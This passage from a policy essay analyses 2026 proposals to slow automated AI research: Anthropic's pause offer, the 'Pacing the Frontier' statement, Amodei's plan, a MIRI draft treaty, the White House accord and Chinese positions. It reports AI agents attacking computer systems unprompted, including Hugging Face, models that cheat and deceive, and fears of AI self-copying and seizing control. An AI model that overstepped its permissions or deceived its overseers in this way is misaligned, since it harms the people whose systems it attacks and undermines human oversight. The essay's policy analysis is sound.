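The systems needed to verify a pause did not exist, so the offer required nothing of Anthropic at the time. Anthropic said a useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules for what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. It warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued "could inherit the lead". Shulman and Armstrong had foreseen many of these problems in 2011. Anthropic added that a pause by one company alone would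 mostly change which company was in front.

Foreign policy writers soon discussed the paper. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein read it as a proposal for arms control and thought Anthropic had understated both the danger and the obstacles. He also predicted a much faster intelligence explosion than the company had. He expected the time needed for innovation to shrink from months to "literally seconds", although Anthropic had said that the supply of computing power would limit even fully automated research. Claude had made a small model's training code run 52 times faster, but Goldstein took this to mean that Claude could run its own code 52 times faster.

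Employees made the next appeal in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement published on 28 July. It asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build the technical and political means "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its website later listed 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

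The signatories ask for the ability to slow down automated AI development only, and they do not call for a slowdown yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the statement, gives this as one reason so many people could sign. Someone who thought the evidence too weak to justify a slowdown could still want the option, and nobody had to endorse a particular view of the risks. The broad support is therefore good evidence that people in the industry took steps 1 and 2 of the recursion argument seriously, but poor evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

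Some of them used the older vocabulary in their personal comments. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wrote of "the coming intelligence explosion", and Leo Gao of OpenAI compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky had in 2008. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the day after publication that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development. He also said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

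Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

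His plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law may forbid competitors to make such agreements by themselves.
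- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. He wrote that studying that behaviour in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do cheat, deceive and break into systems, so researchers could use any extra time to study them, and he hoped for a year or two.

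Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin, who used to work on the national security risks of foreign investment at the US Treasury, was unsure whether their agreement would lead to much. Each company feared that a rival would take advantage if it slowed down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the essay appeared.

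### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei promised that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He had defended that lead for years. Three weeks before the conditional offer to pause, on 14 May, while Trump was visiting China, Anthropic published a paper on competition with China in which it said that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". According to The Decoder's summary, Anthropic argued that Washington could secure a lasting advantage through 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its controls on chips and models.

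In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) found a contradiction in the September essay. He agreed that the United States could not just stop while China continued, but he thought Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous was "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he saw no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

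The two halves of Amodei's position are consistent. He believes that people can build AI safely if they take enough time, but may lose control of it if they do not. On that view, a lead is valuable because the leader can use some of it to work on safety, which was also Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a two-year lead. An authoritarian government with the lead could misuse an AI it controlled, or be just as careless as anyone else.

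In January 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek about seven to ten months behind the American companies. If that gap still held, and the United States halved its pace for two years while China continued at full speed, the United States would lose a year's progress and finish two to five months behind. Its lead would therefore be too short to provide the year or two that Amodei wants, so China would also have to slow down or be held back.

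*America First*, a newsletter article, suggests that an American slowdown might also slow China. If foreign laboratories depend on learning from American models, they will have less to learn when American companies release new capabilities more slowly. If half of China's progress comes from following American work and the United States halves its pace, China's pace falls to three quarters. Over two years, China then gains six months on the United States instead of twelve, and an American lead of seven to ten months shrinks to one to four months instead of disappearing. The article calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Until that is measured, this is the most promising answer to the charge of inconsistency, but a government could not safely rely on it.

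Others attacked Amodei from the opposite side, as Leavy (2026) did in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Two days earlier, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* had reported that China called the appeal a "Cold War tactic". These conflicting complaints fit different versions of the plan. A slowdown that only Americans observed would help China catch up, while one that both countries observed could preserve America's lead for longer.

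Kokotajlo's corrected arithmetic, applied in reverse, shows that an equal slowdown would lengthen the time China spends behind. Suppose China is 300 ideas behind and finds 100 a year, so that it reaches America's present position in three years. If both countries work at half speed, America is still 300 ideas ahead, but China needs six years to reach that position. Amodei would also keep the restrictions on selling chips to China, as he confirmed in November. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder what they would gain from this, unless they think losing control of AI is a greater danger than staying second.

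### The draft treaty

In November 2025, seven months before Anthropic's June paper, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They proposed a much stricter agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous progress towards superintelligence while letting people go on using existing AI.

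The draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and members would have to declare and monitor smaller runs above 10²². Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors could monitor. The chip limit reinforces the training ban, because 16 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year and would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

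Like the limits that Harris and colleagues proposed, the ban on large training runs would weaken as software improved. With efficiency tripling each year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start, slightly more than the usual estimate for GPT-4. Automated research would weaken the ban even faster. Scher and colleagues therefore wanted to prohibit the research as well, including work that would make the agreement harder to verify. This is the most intrusive part of their plan, because inspectors would have to watch scientists as well as chips. It also responds most directly to the recursion argument, since a software intelligence explosion needs no new chips for an inspector to find.

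Amodei would let training continue at a pace evaluators could match, while the draft treaty would stop it until people could show that it was safe. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. The MIRI writers agreed that the political will for their treaty did not exist. But their plan avoids the problem of the preserved lead, because a country gains much less from a lead once everyone has stopped.

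### What the White House accord covers

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" as their term for all artificial intelligence, so the accord's title does not refer to superintelligence in the usual sense. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

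The two-page accord calls for companies to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole arrangement. The risks it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without anyone intending it.

The list in Mascellino's account includes neither automated AI research nor any limit on the speed of progress. A company could choose to include skill at AI research among the capabilities it monitors, but those terms do not require it to. The accord therefore addresses one of the two worries in Amodei's September essay, agents that attack computer systems, but not the acceleration he had put first.

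The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was more generous, writing that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The resemblance is only partial, because an auditor who checks a company's controls may never see how much of its research is done by AI, whereas an embedded evaluator with an employee's access probably would.

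### Whether China shares the premise

The Chinese government could enter an agreement because it fears an accident, even if it does not accept the recursion argument's claim that the first country to automate research would rule the others. Chinese official texts contain more evidence of the fear of an accident.

In the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee raised the possibility that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Good had the same worry about control decades earlier. China's main plan for AI, the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, emphasizes adoption. The State Council wanted AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets suggest that China's leaders were measuring success in 2025 by how widely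 people used AI, but they do not prove that China is ignoring the frontier, since a government can pursue adoption and superintelligence at once.

By then, Chinese scientists had already addressed self-improvement. In March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues such as Yoshua Bengio in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without people's explicit approval and help. The researchers were speaking for themselves, but the statement shows that limiting recursive self-improvement is not purely an American idea.

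Some Chinese executives find the prospect attractive. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's destination was AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point and described a later stage in which AI improves itself by building its own training systems and upgrading its own design. Wu was promoting a cloud computing business. Much like Solomonoff in 1985, he accepted steps 1 and 2 of the argument but did not claim that the first company or country to reach that stage would dominate the rest.

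In November 2026 an article in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, used the phrase "intelligence explosion." The party's press had taken up Good's idea, but a writer can use the phrase without accepting steps 3 and 4.

Diplomacy has so far focused on preventing accidents. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help prevent the false alarms that make mutual sabotage so dangerous, and neither government would have to reveal how far its research has advanced to use it. In November Trump and Xi spoke about guardrails, which could mean anything from a hotline to a ban on automated research. More specific commitments are possible. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two countries do not yet have a comparable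 agreement on AI that builds AI.

### A race that may create itself

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks Western writers have largely imagined China's part in the race to AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to get there first and use AGI to dominate the world. American companies, officials and commentators had nonetheless made such an effort central to their case for moving fast and avoiding regulation.

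He also warned that the story could come true. If Washington restricts chip sales and announces that it must win, Chinese leaders may reasonably conclude that the United States is seeking dominance. They might then start the crash programme that Americans had wrongly attributed to them, and Americans would take it as proof of their original claim. Each government would be responding sensibly to the other, although neither had initially wanted a race.

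The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly describes how American concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to the concern that China might gain "unspecified advantages" if it reached AGI first. US policy then combined support for American companies with efforts to slow China, beginning with the export controls of October 2022. The word "unspecified" is fair, since even the congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI did not explain how AGI would make a country's lead last.

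The best reply is that a government's intentions are hard to see and can change quickly. Liang and Wu were open about wanting AGI or more, and the Chinese state has considerable influence over its companies. The United States had no government AGI project in 2025 either, but several of its private companies were racing to build AGI, so a Chinese official who looked only at federal programmes would have misjudged it. If automated research does speed progress up sharply, a country might also have too little time to respond after its rival changed its mind.

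This is a good argument for watching Chinese laboratories closely and for building ways to verify an agreement early, but a much weaker one for racing. An American sprint would be most likely to change Chinese intentions for the worse if they are still unsettled. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence also describes 2025, and the prophecy may have begun to fulfil itself since then. Showing that a race started from a mistake would not stop it, though it might persuade both sides that they had less to lose by slowing down.

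Martin's account of why no American AI company wants to slow down alone would apply just as well if China had no AI industry, because the companies would still be competing with one another.

### Where assistance ends

An agreement to limit recursive self-improvement has to define the term, which Anthropic used in two ways within about three months. In the June paper it meant an AI that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and the company wrote, "We are not there yet". In September, Amodei applied it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that it was "starting to happen". In 2026, a ban using the June definition would have changed nothing at Anthropic, but one using the September definition would have outlawed much of the company's daily work.

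The June paper draws the boundary according to who directs the research. In one possible future, AI does most of the work while people choose the direction and judge the results. In another, AI builds its successors and people mainly oversee and check the work. The distinction is clear in principle, but research could speed up greatly before anyone crossed that boundary. Anthropic estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5 percent, and people do it no faster than before while AI does everything else almost instantly, research would run about 20 times as fast, given enough chips, with people still directing it.

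The red line from the Beijing meeting depends instead on whether people approve and help. It would cover a model that retrained itself in secret, but it barely specifies how carefully people must review changes. An engineer who approved a thousand changes a day could meet the approval requirement while understanding very few of them. Anthropic found in 2026 that its engineers' reviews were delaying AI-written code, and it uses another copy of Claude to check that code for faults.

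The draft treaty limits computing power and prohibits certain kinds of research no matter who does them, so it does not matter whether a person or a model had the idea. These rules would also stop a great deal of ordinary human research.

In November Amodei proposed American legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Such limits would directly address the fear that AI will progress too fast for anyone to supervise. The authorities would not have to decide how much of a discovery to credit to the AI, but they would have to measure the speed of progress soon enough to act on it. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff could place the company's speedup only between 1.5 and 2.8 times. If the legal limit had been twice the earlier pace, they could not have said whether the company was exceeding it.
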